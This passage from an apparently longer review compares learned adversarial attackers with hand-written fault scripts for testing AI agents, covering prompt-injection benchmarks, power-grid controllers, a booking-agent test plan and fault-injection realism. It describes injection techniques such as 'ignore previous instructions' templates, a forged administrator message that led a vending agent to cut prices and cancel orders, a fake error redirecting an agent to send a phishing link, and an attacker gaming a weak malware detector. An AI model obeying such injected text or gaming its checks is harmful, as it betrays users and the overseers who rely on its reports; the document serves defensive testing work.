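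AutoInject also uses AgentDojo. Chen and colleagues combined the benchmark's user tasks with attackers' goals to make 949 pairs, and compared AutoInject with six hand-written templates. One template tells the agent to ignore its previous instructions, and another presents the attack as an important message from the user. AutoInject could test up to 260 attacks on each pair and stopped early if one fully succeeded. The table also adds up the six templates' success rates to give an upper limit on the success rate of a tester who runs every template once on every pair.

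| Model under attack | Best template | All six templates, at most | AutoInject |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 23.6% | 45.0% | 58.0% |
| GPT-4.1-nano | 20.5% | 66.5% | 48.0% |
| GPT-5-nano | 1.6% | 5.0% | 11.5% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (144 banking pairs) | 5.7% | 11.3% | 12.6% |

AutoInject beat the best single template on all four models. On Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5-nano, it would also have clearly beaten a tester who tried all six templates. On GPT-4.1-nano, that tester might have matched or beaten AutoInject, depending on how much the templates differed in which pairs they succeeded on.

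Six tries are still far fewer than 260. If every pair were equally easy, an attacker that succeeded once in 300 tries would reach 58% over 260 tries. Measuring how much of AutoInject's success comes from learning therefore requires comparing it with other methods that can also make many tries. Chen and colleagues did this on the banking tasks by removing parts of the system. In the table, "feedback" means comparing each attack with the best one so far.

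| Attacker | Success on GPT-4.1-nano | Success on GPT-5-nano |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained model, no feedback | 90.5% | 17.4% |
| Untrained model, with feedback | 88.3% | 19.4% |
| Trained model, no feedback | 95.1% | 25.0% |
| Full AutoInject | 97.7% | 36.6% |

On the easier target, repeated guesses by a small untrained model did nearly as well as the full system. Learning helped most on the harder target, GPT-5-nano, where training and feedback together roughly doubled the success rate. An evolutionary search, which keeps the best attacks and asks a language model to vary them, reached 13.9% on the same tasks with the same limit on tries. The search came close to AutoInject on one small open model (40.0% against 42.5%) and matched it on another (35.0%).

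*PISmith* compares its learned attacker with templates on single tries, so extra tries during the test can't explain the gaps between them. On AgentDojo, the attacker succeeded on GPT-4o-mini in 62% of tries, compared with 23% for the best template, and on GPT-5-nano in 24%, compared with 2%. However, the attacker had practised against the same models in training, and had also trained on AgentDojo's office tasks, which were part of the test.

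Training an attacker does not guarantee that it will find more failures than a hand-written test. *PISmith* reports single-try success rates of 5% for an attacker trained with ordinary group-relative policy optimisation and 7% for a hand-written attack that combined several tricks, both against Meta-SecAlign-8B, a smaller model trained to resist prompt injections. The paper's full method reached 87% because it kept the attacker trying different approaches and gave more weight to its rare successes.

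The small number of tries also makes one of Saban's results hard to interpret. He ran an automated attacker on his simulated websites, and it failed in all 100 runs, as the hand-written attacks had. The attacker added random tokens to a template and, after each try, kept or changed them depending on the result. It had five tries at each of ten combinations of task and template on each of the two models. Its only feedback was whether an attack had worked, and none did, so it was in effect guessing. An attacker that succeeds on average once in 300 tries would still have a 72% chance of failing 100 times in a row.

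Saban argues that wording optimised by reinforcement learning explains most of the gap between his results and the high rates in earlier papers. His experiment does not establish this, because he did not run a trained attacker on the newer models. He acknowledges that a trained attacker with more tries might succeed.

### Learned text on a hand-written template

In AutoInject, the trained model adds only a short string to the end of a human-written template that contains the attacker's request. Part of the 58% on Gemini 2.5 Flash may therefore be due to the template.

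It is unclear how large that part is. Chen and colleagues say AutoInject started from AgentDojo's direct template, which by itself succeeded on Gemini 2.5 Flash in only 0.5% of cases. But their appendix prints the text of the important-message template, which succeeded in 23.6%. If AutoInject started from the direct template, nearly all of its success depends on what it added, whereas the important-message template would already account for up to two fifths of it.

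Some of the added strings look like nothing a person would write. One family repeats the word "allelujah" among fragments of Latin and English. These strings seem to support the first premise, though Chen and colleagues suspect that the odd words came from examples in the attacker's own instructions. The most successful of them, AutoInject's best all-purpose string, worked on 70 of the 949 pairs (7.4%) with Gemini 2.5 Flash, less than a third of the success rate of the best hand-written template. AutoInject is stronger when it fits a string to each task.

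### Permitted changes in power-grid control

In *On the Definition of Robustness and Resilience of AI Agents*, Tjhay, Bessa and Paulos (2025) compared test generators that worked under different rules. They tested an AI controller that prevents power-grid overloads by changing how the grid's lines connect. They ran 35 episodes on a simulated 14-node network, each lasting up to 28 days (8,064 five-minute steps).

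Three kinds of perturbation agent altered the controller's readings of power generation, demand and line flows, but did not change the grid itself. The controller could cause a real blackout only by acting on a false reading.

- The random agent imitated faulty meters. At each step, with a probability between 20% and 100%, it chose another reading and either set it to zero or multiplied it by a random factor. Each fault lasted half an hour on average.
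- The gradient-based agent changed readings by at most 10% at every step. It tested how small changes affected the controller's preferences, then moved the readings in the direction that made the best action look less attractive.
- The trained agent used reinforcement learning to decide when to act and what to do. It could replace up to three readings with zero or a very large number. It could also make changes of up to 10% that pushed the controller towards a particular action.

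The trained agent cut the controller's total reward and survival time to below 30% of normal. With the other two, both measures mostly stayed above 90%, except when the random agent added a fault at every step. The two measures are linked, because a failed grid earns no further reward.

| Measure | Random agent | Gradient-based agent | Trained agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actions changed per 1,000 steps | 6 to 34 | 1.7 | 53 |
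| Similarity of the new action to the original | 0.004 to 0.005 | 0.240 | 0.025 |
| Area between normal and perturbed reward, per 1,000 steps | 47 to 146 | 10 | 109 |
| Drops in reward per 1,000 steps | 0.64 to 0.88 | 0.62 | 0.38 |
| Steps taken to restore the state of the grid | 288 to 339 | 452 | 1,057 |

The trained agent changed the most decisions and left the grid in an unusual state the longest, but it was not the most harmful on every measure. Reward dropped less often under the trained agent than under the others. At two of its five settings, the random agent caused a larger gap in reward per 1,000 steps. The random agent also made the controller's actions less similar to the original ones. The trained agent probably did most of its damage by making the grid fail early, which measures averaged over the surviving steps don't capture.

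Tjhay and colleagues conclude that the trained agent reveals weaknesses that the others miss. It did find more damaging sequences, but learning may not be the reason. Only the trained agent could insert a very large number, while the gradient-based agent could change each reading by at most 10%. A controller that receives a reading showing an enormous load on a line may react badly regardless of how the timing was chosen.

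However, the random agent was not simply weaker, since at its highest setting it had about six faulty readings active at a time, while the trained agent replaced three readings in one action. A fairer experiment would let a random agent choose from the same list of changes as the trained agent and act as often. If the grid then survived, the trained agent probably succeeded because of its choice of target and timing. If the grid failed just as early, a three-line script that inserts very large numbers would be enough to find the problem.

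### GPT-Red and human attackers

GPT-Red was trained with far more computing power than the other attackers. Wallace and colleagues started from GPT-5.5 and trained it in self-play, with many defending models learning at the same time. The training used about as much computing power as the reinforcement-learning stage of OpenAI's recent production models.

Wallace and colleagues restricted the attacker, GPT-Red, to changes that a real opponent might make. It could edit one tool response or a small set of ordinary files, such as a search result or a downloaded market report, but not the user's instructions to the agent. Attacks that failed automatic checks for these rules earned no reward. Before submitting an attack, GPT-Red could try it on the defending model and use the result to revise it.

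For the main comparison, Wallace and colleagues recreated scenarios from the first round of the public competition, with GPT-5.1 as the defending model. GPT-Red had not trained on these scenarios. According to OpenAI's announcement, it succeeded in 84% of them, compared with 13% for human red-teamers.

This comparison is with people, so it doesn't directly show that GPT-Red finds more failures than a script. It is also unclear how well the 13% represents what people can do. In the original competition, 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models, and Dziemian and colleagues note that a small number of skilled participants disproportionately influenced the results. Participants could test several versions before submitting one for judgement, and 12.8% of all submissions succeeded. Wallace and colleagues describe the comparison with GPT-Red as one of average success rates,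 whereas OpenAI's announcement describes it as a share of scenarios. If the 13% is also a share of individual attacks, it is weak evidence of how many scenarios a determined team would eventually break.

The competition's headline success rates per attempt ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. If attempts were independent and equally likely to succeed, the chance of at least one success in 50 attempts would be 22% for Claude Opus 4.5 and 99% for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

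Wallace and colleagues also tested GPT-5.5 without the additional training. It did about as well as the human red-teamers when it wrote a single attack and could not try it first. It did much better when it could test and revise its attacks, and GPT-Red did better still. Much of the gap between 13% and 84% therefore comes from access to the defending model rather than from training.

A separate test shows more clearly what the training added. GPT-Red and the untrained GPT-5.5 used the same tools to attack a coding agent in ten data-theft scenarios, with three runs each. They made similar progress on the easy scenarios, but on the harder ones GPT-5.5 stalled while GPT-Red kept finding attacks. This matches the AutoInject results, where training helped little against an easy target and much more against a hard one.

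GPT-Red also attacked a real system called Vendy, an AI agent built by Andon Labs that runs a vending machine in OpenAI's office. Vendy talks to customers on Slack, sets prices and orders stock. GPT-Red received a description of Vendy and practised on a simulation before attacking the live agent. It had three goals: to cut the price of an expensive item to 50 cents, to have Vendy order an item worth over $100 and offer it for 50 cents, and to cancel another customer's order. It achieved all three, using false metadata that made its message appear to come from a trusted administrator.

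The test is valuable because the attacks worked outside the simulation. But it doesn't show whether learned attacks work better than hand-written ones, since neither a person nor a script attempted the same goals. Pretending to be an administrator is an old trick, and a hand-written message might have worked too. Wallace and colleagues caution that GPT-Red's results do not mean it is better than people in general, because people may think of scenarios or kinds of attack that it does not try.

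### What counts as the same effort

None of the four main comparisons gives both sides the same total effort. AutoInject can use up to 260 queries on a pair, about 43 times as many as the six used by the six templates. Chen and colleagues report that using all 260 takes about an hour and a half on one graphics processor, so 949 pairs could take up to 59 days. But the templates took human work to write, and AutoInject can attack a new model without anyone writing more.

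The difference is harder to measure for GPT-Red. Its training was the largest published safety run of its kind, whereas the first round of the human competition offered $40,000 in prizes. But OpenAI can reuse the trained attacker on many agents and scenarios, and it can produce far more attacks than people practically could. A company that releases new models every few months may well recover the cost, but a small team with one booking agent probably would not if it had to train such an attacker itself.

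*PISmith* reports one of the few results that account for training. Its trained attacker succeeded more often than methods that start a new search for each case, and it used fewer total queries to the defending model. This supports training one attacker for many cases, but the comparison was with automated searches, not fixed templates, which would have needed far fewer queries than either.

The third premise is therefore well supported if effort means the number of attempts during a test. Well-trained attackers found more successful prompt injections than templates did in single tries. On a hard target, they also found more than guessing or search did with a similar number of tries. The premise remains unproven if effort includes training, computing power and human work. Most of the evidence also concerns attacks written as text. Of the four experiments, only the power-grid one included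 accidental faults, and its trained agent had options that the random agent lacked.

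## What hand-written rules still do better, and how to combine the two

The case for learned adversaries also depends on the assumption that the failures they find are as useful as those found by scripts. A useful failure is real and avoidable, and developers can learn something new from it and reproduce it to test a fix. Scripts have an advantage because a person chose the fault and can repeat it. Failures found by learned adversaries often don't meet all these conditions, although testers can correct some of the problems.

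### Many successes, few techniques

Suppose one kind of hotel review misleads the booking agent 30% of the time and a very different kind 20% of the time. An adversary starts by writing both equally often, and after each round of training it writes each kind in proportion to its successes in that round. The ratio of the first kind to the second then grows by a factor of 1.5 per round, so after ten rounds the adversary writes the first kind 98% of the time. The second kind rarely appears in the test results by then, even though it still misleads the agent 20% of the time.

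*Tracing Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming* (Tava, 2026) measured this narrowing in an attacker rewarded only for success. It tracked how much the attacks on the same request differed in meaning, relative to those of the untrained model. After 12 training updates, the attacks kept 50% of their original variety against a fixed target and 89% against a target that was also learning. The learning target only delayed the narrowing, though. In three other runs where both sides learned, the attacks kept 61% to 63% after 24 updates to the attacker (Tava, *Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming*, 2026). The comparison between fixed and learning targets had only one run per condition, so the size of the gap is uncertain. If the gap holds up, attacks lose variety faster against a fixed component, which is what testers usually want to test.

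In *Training a General Purpose Automated Red Teaming Model*, Padmakumar, Derczynski and colleagues (2026) tried to avoid this by training one small model on 15 goals, such as eliciting insults or software licence keys, with many example requests and disguises for each. Its success rate on those goals rose from 33.9% to 85%. On new goals, such as eliciting malware, it rose only from 20.9% to 29.4%, and the successful attacks were slightly less varied than those of the untrained model. These figures are not fully comparable, because a language model judged attacks on the trained goals and simple detection programs judged attacks on the new ones. Another version of the attacker, trained against a different target, reached 37.8% on the new goals.

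One remedy is to reward variety as well as success, as OpenAI's *Advancing red teaming with people and AI* (2024) describes. When Padmakumar and colleagues added such a reward, both variety and success on new goals improved in one setting, but training collapsed in another.

A narrow set of attacks can also mislead developers who use it for training. *AUTOPI* (Damianakis and Psounis, 2026) cites an experiment in which developers added learned attacks based on two templates to a model's training. The success rate of an unfamiliar kind of attack then rose from 25.7% to 30.7%. A hand-written script also repeats itself, but its author knows how many different faults it contains. With a learned adversary, many successful attacks may exploit the same problem, so someone has to sort them to count the distinct problems.

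### Failures that no one could have avoided

Adaptive stress testing looks for the most likely failure, and for a car this is often a crash that no driver could have prevented. In *Adaptive Stress Testing with Reward Augmentation for Autonomous Vehicle Validation*, Corso, Du and colleagues (2019) simulated two cars approaching a crosswalk with a pedestrian on each side. In all 25 failures the search returned, the first car stopped well before the crosswalk and a pedestrian then came too close to the car.

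Corso and colleagues changed the reward so that a collision counts only if the car behaved improperly for more than a set share of the run. They took the definition of proper behaviour from Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, a set of driving rules that specifies safe distances and how to respond when the distance is too short. For a car approaching a stationary obstacle at speed v, with no reaction delay, the safe distance is

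v² / (2b)

where b is the braking that the rules require. At 40 km/h (11.1 m/s) and the study's setting of 0.7 times gravity, this is about 9 metres. If a pedestrian steps out 5 metres ahead and the car immediately brakes that hard, it has behaved properly even if it hits them.

In a test with one car and one pedestrian, the car was not at fault in most of the collisions found with the old reward. With the new reward, the car had behaved improperly before every collision, usually for more than a quarter of the run. In one case, sensor noise led the car to drive straight at the pedestrian without stopping.

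Corso and colleagues separately tried rewarding crashes that differed from those already found. In the scene with two cars, pedestrians still caused 15 of the 25 failures, but in 4 the first car braked too little and in 6 the second car followed too closely. The reward for variety therefore reduced repetition but left many unavoidable failures in the results.

The correction for fault worked because people had already written down what a careful driver should do. The booking agent needs a similar standard for cases such as an all-day outage, when no agent could get a ticket. Testers can check whether a failure was avoidable by running a simple reference program, which follows the booking rules step by step, under the same faults. If the reference program also fails, the agent may not be to blame.

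### Gaming the oracle

Suppose an oracle reports a double payment in 1 in 100 harmless runs, while real double payments occur in 1 in 1,000 runs. An adversary rewarded for these reports will encounter the false alarm about ten times as often as the real failure, so it will probably learn to trigger the false alarm.

This happened when Padmakumar and colleagues trained an attacker on the single goal of eliciting malware. Their detection program checked only whether the reply contained code, because no program can reliably decide whether code is malicious. The attacker learned to ask for a "script for security purposes", which often produced code and earned the full reward. The researchers found no significant cases of this when they trained on many goals and had a language model answer a list of questions about each reply.

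The detector also made the opposite mistake, marking many attacks as failures when they had produced code in a form it didn't recognise, such as PowerShell scripts. A script-based test with the same detector would make both mistakes too, but its faults would not shift towards the cases the detector gets wrong. Testers who train an adversary should therefore check the failures it finds with a second oracle that wasn't used in the reward, and read a sample themselves. For the booking agent, the second oracle could be the payment provider's ledger.

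### Does a find apply to anything else?

A learned adversary might exploit a quirk of one component that disappears in the next version. In *Improving Robustness of Reinforcement Learning for Power System Control with Adversarial Training*, Pan, Lee and colleagues (2021) tested this on a simulated grid with 59 power lines. They trained adversaries to disconnect lines, at most once every 50 steps, and used each one against three AI controllers. The KAIST controller had won a 2020 competition, the Nanyang controller had come third, and D3QN was a basic controller for comparison. The table gives the number of five-minute steps before a blackout, out of a possible 864.

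| Adversary | KAIST | Nanyang | D3QN |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 790 | 451 | 128 |
| Trained on KAIST | 18 | 98 | 27 |
| Trained on Nanyang | 118 | 186 | 27 |
| Trained on D3QN | 444 | 409 | 25 |

The adversary trained against the KAIST controller did more damage to the Nanyang controller than the adversary trained against Nanyang itself. Pan and colleagues infer that the KAIST-trained adversary learned which lines the grid depends on, rather than a weakness specific to KAIST. The adversary trained against D3QN transferred poorly, presumably because it could learn little from attacking a controller that fails so easily. The figures for attacked controllers use the worst of three attempts, which exaggerates the damage somewhat, but the pattern is clear.

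An attack that works against many controllers is likely to stay useful for longer, but it is less informative about any one of them. If losing a particular power line defeats every controller, the weakness may be in the grid. A script might also have found that line, since the adversary could choose from only about ten lines, roughly a sixth of the total. Pan and colleagues had already excluded the lines whose loss caused an immediate blackout.

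The strongest evidence that learned failures are valuable comes from Pan and colleagues' next experiment, which trained KAIST against different adversaries. Training against the learned adversary increased its survival under random disconnections from 65 to 308 steps, and under the learned adversary from 46 to 333. Training against random disconnections raised the first figure to only 102 steps and lowered the second to 24. The learned failures were clearly more useful here as training material, regardless of what they revealed about the original controller.

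Yin and colleagues found that prompt injections can also transfer between models, but Padmakumar and colleagues' attacker improved much less on new goals than on familiar ones. A tester should therefore check the kind of transfer that matters, such as to the next version of the agent or to a different task. The tester can compare two agents using a timeout without this check, because it is the same fault for both.

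### Repeating the test

Anyone can rerun a published failure script on a new agent. Learned attacks are harder to reproduce because developers often keep them private, partly to avoid helping real attackers. Damianakis and Psounis could find no public code for GPT-Red or for the search attack by Nasr and colleagues, and Padmakumar and colleagues published only a few examples of their attacks. Even with the attack text, nobody can repeat a test on a hosted model after the company retires that model. Damianakis and Psounis therefore release every attack their system generated, with the model versions and dates, so that others can at least try the same text on a different model.

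Agents vary from run to run, as *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (2026) also notes, so even a script doesn't guarantee identical results. But when the fault is fixed, the variation comes from the agent and its surroundings. An adversary that writes new attacks each time adds a second source of variation, so a lower success rate may be due only to chance. It is better to compare versions of an agent on the same saved attacks, and to use new attacks to find new problems.

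### What a clean result establishes

If a search finds no failure, the agent may be robust, or the search may have been poor. Damianakis and Psounis cite an example from Google DeepMind. Gemini 3.8 Flash withstood an adaptive attacker in 60% of scenarios, with 150 attempts each. When the attacker could use only one technique, which disguises text as a new turn in the conversation, the model withstood it in just 36%. The general search could also have used this technique, so it had missed attacks that would have worked.

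A full pass over a list of faults supports a more definite claim. Suppose the booking agent passes 30 runs with each of 200 single faults, or 6,000 runs in all. With 95% confidence, its average failure rate across those faults, weighted equally, is below about 3/6,000, or 0.05%. The limit for any one fault is much weaker, at about 10%, and a limit that holds for all 200 faults at once is about 24%.

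These numbers apply only to the listed faults, one at a time, on the tested trips, but the tester can state these limits exactly. The tester can't do an equivalent calculation for a failed search, because the search's attempts are not a random sample. The tester can report only which changes the search could make, how many attempts it had, and which techniques it tried.

### A written list as the search space

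AutoPI, the system by Damianakis and Psounis, combines a hand-written list with an adaptive search. The list is a taxonomy of prompt injections that has six classes, such as obfuscation and social engineering, divided into 34 techniques and 132 sub-techniques. For each scenario, the search proceeds in three steps:

1. Try one ready-made attack.
2. Ask a language model to write a new attack for each of the 132 sub-techniques.
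3. Rewrite each failed attack up to three times with the same sub-technique, using another model's diagnosis of why it failed.

The search takes at most 1 + 132 + 396 = 529 attempts and stops at the first success. In one scenario, a user asks an agent to summarise a web article and send the summary to Alice. AutoPI succeeded on the seventh attempt with a fake error message that said the summary was blocked and the fallback was to send Alice a phishing link.

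Damianakis and Psounis compared this full sweep with a version that only refines the ready-made attack, and with attackers from other papers. These included the attacker that Yin and colleagues trained in stages, and PIMiner, which builds a library of strategies before it attacks. The target was the open model Qwen3.6-35B, on AgentDojo's simulated tasks. The success rates come from runs where every attacker had about the same compute limit, including training, but the technique counts for the other papers' attackers come from longer runs.

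| Attacker | Scenarios with a success | Techniques that worked, out of 34 |
|---|---|---|
| Yin and colleagues | 84.1% | 21 |
| AutoPI, refining one attack | 68.2% | 20 |
| PIMiner | 57.3% | 22 |
| AutoPI, full sweep | 42.9% | 31 |

The attacker with the highest success rate used a claim of authority in over 99% of its successes. The full sweep succeeded in about half as many scenarios but found ten more techniques that worked. The attacker is therefore better for testing whether an agent can be broken, and the sweep for finding out what to fix.

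The technique count favours AutoPI because it uses the same taxonomy that AutoPI searches. The language models that labelled the attacks did not know which attacker had produced each one, which reduces the risk of biased labels. When the count uses the same number of successes from each attacker, AutoPI's lead over PIMiner shrinks to 22.9 techniques against 20.4. Against the more robust Claude Haiku 5.5, the full sweep succeeded in 6 of 97 scenarios, PIMiner and the attacker by Yin and colleagues in 5 each, and the ready-made attack alone in 4. These differences are too small to mean much.

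AutoPI searches without training its own attacker, but a trained attacker could work through the same list. The approach should also work for accidental faults. The grid of symptoms and hand-overs described earlier could guide a search, so that it has to try every cell instead of returning to the first one that failed.

### Letting the program supply the list

For a system of several agents, the list can come from the program itself. *FLARE* (Hui, Li and colleagues, 2026) adapts coverage-guided fuzzing, which keeps changing a test and favours changes that reach new behaviour. A language model reads the source code and prompts, then writes down what each agent should do, which tools it may call, who may speak after whom, and when the work should end. It also lists the possible behaviours. FLARE then varies the agents' underlying models, their randomness settings and, where the rules allow,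 the order in which they start. It leaves the user's request unchanged so that the written expectations still apply.

After the runs, one model compares the logs with the expectations and a second reviews the failures the first reports. In 16 open-source applications, FLARE covered 96.9% of the listed paths between agents and found 56 functional failures and 5 crashes. In one application, an agent got stuck in a loop because it had to speak twice in a row to end the job, and the rules did not allow that. In another, an agent told to analyse property in Rome analysed property in Milan.

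Three older fuzzing tools each found between 2 and 6 crashes and no functional failures. This result reflects the oracle more than the search, because those tools could detect only crashes. One of them covered 87.4% of the paths between agents, the highest of the three. Another had the highest coverage of behaviours within agents, at 90.1% compared with FLARE's 91.1%.

Three reviewers found errors in 3 of the 64 parts of FLARE's written expectations. A more basic limit is that the expectations come from the developers' own code and prompts. If the developers forget to forbid double payments in the booking agent's prompt, FLARE may not count one as a failure. Developers should therefore add their own rules before the search begins.

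### Saving finds as fixed tests

Once a search has found a failure, developers can turn it into a script. *Chronicle* (Chawla and Koul, 2026) records every model reply and tool result in a failed run, then replays some of them while running new code at the point developers want to test. In one of its six incidents, an agent issued a refund after taking the amount from the order number. The test replays the model's mistaken request and checks whether the new refund tool blocks it.

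The tests failed on the faulty code in all six incidents and passed on both the fixes and harmless edits. Chawla and Koul then made 192 small changes to the fixed tools. The tests detected 51 of them, and none of the other 141 let the recorded action through. But 110 of the changes did not affect how the tools handled the recorded input, so no test based on that recording could have caught them. For example, a refund tool might block the recorded amount but still allow another that is just as wrong.

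The model's reply also comes from the recording, which makes the test fast and repeatable but leaves the model untested. To find out whether a new model still makes the mistake, developers have to run it live several times. *AgentAssay* (2026) gives the example of a customer-support agent that routes 93% of tickets correctly on Monday and 71% on Wednesday, after the provider silently updates the model. A hundred runs on each day would reveal such a drop, but with ten runs it could easily be mistaken for chance variation. *CASPER* (2026) recommends judging groups of related cases together, because one failed case does not show that a language-model system has become worse.

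### A test plan for the booking agent

A combined plan could start with the scripted faults, so that the search doesn't waste attempts on problems that a simple test would reveal:

| Test | What changes | Runs |
|---|---|---|
| Control | Nothing | 600 |
| Script | One of 200 single faults, 30 runs each | 6,000 |
| Random sampler | Two faults from the same list | 2,000 |
| Learned adversary | Two faults from the same list | 2,000 |
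| Technique sweep | The text of one hotel review, on 20 trips | Up to 10,580 |

At one minute per run, this takes at most 353 hours, or about 18 hours on 20 machines, plus the time to train the adversary. The random sampler and the learned adversary have the same options and the same number of runs, so any difference between them comes from how they choose among those options. If the sampler finds as much, the developers can skip the training next time. The oracle for every test reads the payment ledger and the airline's records, and ignores the agent's own account of what it did.

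Suppose the learned adversary reports 40 failures. In 12 of them, the airline's platform was down for the whole run, and the reference program could not get a ticket either. The agent charged nothing and told the customer, so the developers correct the oracle, which should have passed those runs. The other 28 are double payments. The developers rerun a few of these, removing one fault at a time, and find that each needs both a lost payment reply and an out-of-date status page. The 40 reported failures therefore probably reveal only one problem in the agent.

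The developers fix it by making the agent reuse a payment's idempotency key whenever it retries that payment. They save a replay that checks the payment code on every change, and a live scenario they run 60 times for each new model. If all 60 runs pass, the rate of double payments in that scenario is below about 5%, with 95% confidence. They also test related cases they did not use while writing the fix, such as a hotel payment or a longer delay, in case the fix works only for the recorded flight.

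They handle the hotel reviews similarly, saving the ones that fooled the agent and grouping them by technique. If a later version falls for a saved review, they rerun its whole group before deciding that the version is worse. They then train or run a new search against the repaired agent, because the old adversary learned to exploit a weakness that no longer exists. They add any new pair of faults the search finds to the script, and the next release has to pass 30 runs with that pair before they begin another search.

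## What "representative" means, and how to match faults to real incidents

The booking agent's test plan gives each single fault 30 runs, whether the fault occurs every day or once in ten years. The results show which faults the agent survives but not how often it will fail in use, and they may mislead even about survival if the scripted faults differ from real ones. Testers usually respond by asking for "representative" faults. The word has at least five meanings, and an injected fault can fit some of them and not others. The table applies each meaning to one fault, in which the wrapper lets a payment go through, discards the provider's reply and returns a timeout:

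| Meaning | Question | Lost payment reply |
|---|---|---|
| Possible | Could it happen in use? | Yes, because networks lose replies |
| Realistic in form | Does the agent receive what the real fault would send it? | Only if the timeout comes after the usual wait, with the provider's own error text |
| Realistic in frequency | Does it happen as often as in use? | No, because the script causes it in every run |
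| Realistic in consequences | Does it do the same damage as the real fault? | Not if the simulated provider ignores idempotency keys that the real one accepts |
| Attractive to an opponent | Would an attacker choose it? | Probably not, since a fraudster earns nothing when a customer pays the airline twice |

Which aspects of a fault need to be realistic depends on the question being tested. A developer who wants to know whether a fix prevents double payments needs a fault with realistic form and consequences, but can cause it in every run. Estimating a failure rate also requires the real frequencies, although testers may inject rare faults more often and weight the results to correct for this. For a security test, past frequency is a poor guide because attackers can write new messages.

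### Realistic form, unrealistic consequences

An injected fault can resemble a real bug but have different effects. Many tools for testing ordinary software don't change a library's code, but corrupt what it returns to the calling program. Lanzaro, Natella and colleagues (2014), in *An Empirical Study of Injected versus Actual Interface Errors*, checked whether bugs inside a library produce that kind of corruption. They put 2,957 small bugs, one at a time, into three widely used libraries, including the database engine SQLite. For each bug, they recorded everything the library wrote to memory that the calling program could access, and compared it with a run without the bug.

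Lanzaro and colleagues injected bugs into libraries because they could not find enough real ones for specific versions, but they chose types of bug that are common in released software. When a bug made a library return a wrong value, it also corrupted other shared data 75.2% of the time. Tools that inject wrong return values leave that other data intact. Other tools flip single bits or bytes, but 50% to 60% of the bugs that corrupted shared data damaged much more than 8 bytes. Depending on the library, the return value was correct in 24% to 78% of failures, so a tester who injects only wrong return values never reproduces those failures.

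The lost payment reply may have the same weakness. The script removes only the reply, but a provider that is losing replies may also be slow to update its payment-status page. In that case, the agent could use the page to check the payment in the test but not in the real incident.

Two sets of faults can even cause failures equally often and still have different consequences. De Rosa, Liguori and Cotroneo (2026), in *Beyond Fixed Fault Models*, injected bugs into OpenStack, which runs cloud data centres. One injector, ProFIPy, applies hand-written rules, such as removing a function call. The other two are language models that the researchers had trained on 5,007 real Python bugs. All three injectors produced usable bugs in the same 37 functions. The rules caused an observable failure in 19 of them, and the models in 18 and 22. The kinds of failure differed, however, as the results for the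 20 functions in OpenStack's computing service show:

| Injector | Service crashed at start-up | Request reported success but the result was unusable |
|---|---|---|
| Hand-written rules | 1 | 7 |
| DeepSeek-Coder | 6 | 2 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder | 5 | 4 |

These numbers are small, and De Rosa and colleagues compared the injectors with one another, not with the failures that real OpenStack bugs cause, so we can't tell from the results which injector has more realistic consequences. There is some reason to doubt the models, though, because a bug that stops a service from starting is unlikely to reach customers. Developers would notice it the first time they ran the program.

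### Bugs that survive testing

Researchers have studied how realistic injected bugs are since the 1990s. Christmansson and Chillarege (1996) used records of bugs in a large IBM operating system to decide which errors to inject. *On the Emulation of Software Faults by Software Fault Injection* (Madeira, Costa and Vieira, 2000) found that an existing tool could not reproduce about 44% of real software faults.

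Durães and Madeira (2006), in *Emulation of Software Faults*, tried to close this gap by classifying 668 bugs from released programs. Eighteen types covered 67.6% of them. The most common was a missing "if" check and the instructions it should have controlled (71 bugs), while 46 bugs were missing function calls. The researchers used such types to build G-SWFIT, which makes the same changes in compiled programs. The mix of broad categories was similar to that in an earlier field study, with algorithm mistakes, for example, making up 40% of bugs in one study and 43% in the other. This suggests that testers can apply the mix from one set of programs to another, at least when the programs are similar.

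G-SWFIT's changes look like real bugs, but they can be in places where no real bug would survive testing. In *Achieving Representative Faultloads in Software Fault Injection*, Natella (2011) injected 76,416 of them, one at a time, into the databases MySQL and PostgreSQL and the operating system RTEMS. He ran each faulty version against 50 of the developers' own tests, for a total of 3.8 million experiments. If a bug made more than half of the tests fail, he assumed that the developers would have caught it before it reached users.

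By this standard, 14.57% of the bugs injected into MySQL, 23.13% in PostgreSQL and 72.23% in RTEMS were not representative. RTEMS is much smaller than the databases and has more thorough tests, so bugs in it are less likely to go undetected. Whether a bug was representative depended on the file and function it was in, but not significantly on its type. Natella therefore recommends choosing locations by measures such as the size of a function and the number of other functions it calls. *On Fault Representativeness of Software Fault Injection* (Natella, Cotroneo and colleagues, 2013) is a journal paper on the same experiments. *IBIR* (2020) instead uses bug reports to guide injection.

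The true shares of unrealistic bugs are probably higher. Developers run all their tests and need only one failure to notice a bug, so a bug that makes 20 out of 50 tests fail would be unlikely to survive either. Moving the threshold would change the figures less than one might expect, because most bugs made either fewer than 20% or more than 90% of the tests fail. Natella also checked that the bugs he considered realistic were hard to find. He took 9,280 MySQL bugs that at most three tests had caught, and ran MySQL with each one for 30 minutes under a demanding workload. Only 2.44% of the bugs caused a failure.

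Similar reasoning applies to the services an agent calls. If an airline's search returned an error for every request, the airline would probably fix it within hours, but a wrong baggage fee on one connecting route could remain for months. If a test of the booking agent injects lasting faults, many of them should therefore be easy to overlook.

### The mix of faults in MCP-Injector

None of this establishes how often an agent's tools fail in each way. Iannillo and colleagues tried to find out for MCP, the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting language models to tools. They built the fault profile for MCP-Injector, their tool with permanent, transient and intermittent schedules, from public discussions of faults:

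1. In September 2025, they collected 1,774 open-source repositories of MCP tool servers from two public registries.
2. From each repository, they took up to 200 recent bug reports and proposed code changes, with all the comments. After filtering, they had 57,240 discussion threads.
3. GPT-4o labelled each thread with a type of failure and its persistence, at a cost of about $800. It classified 42,411 threads as not describing a failure.
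4. They kept the 13,824 threads with a definite type and persistence, and used the share of each combination as its probability in the profile.

MCP-Injector has one operation for each type of failure:

| Type of failure | What the injector does | Share of the profile |
|---|---|---|
| Minor mistake | Alters characters in about 8% of the words in a result | 1.4% |
| Incorrect output | Replaces about 35% of the words with random values | 13.7% |
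| Invalid output | Returns the wrong type of data | 4.0% |
| Explicit error | Returns an error message | 71.2% |
| Delayed response | Waits 30 seconds before returning the result | 1.5% |
| Silent drop | Never replies | 8.2% |

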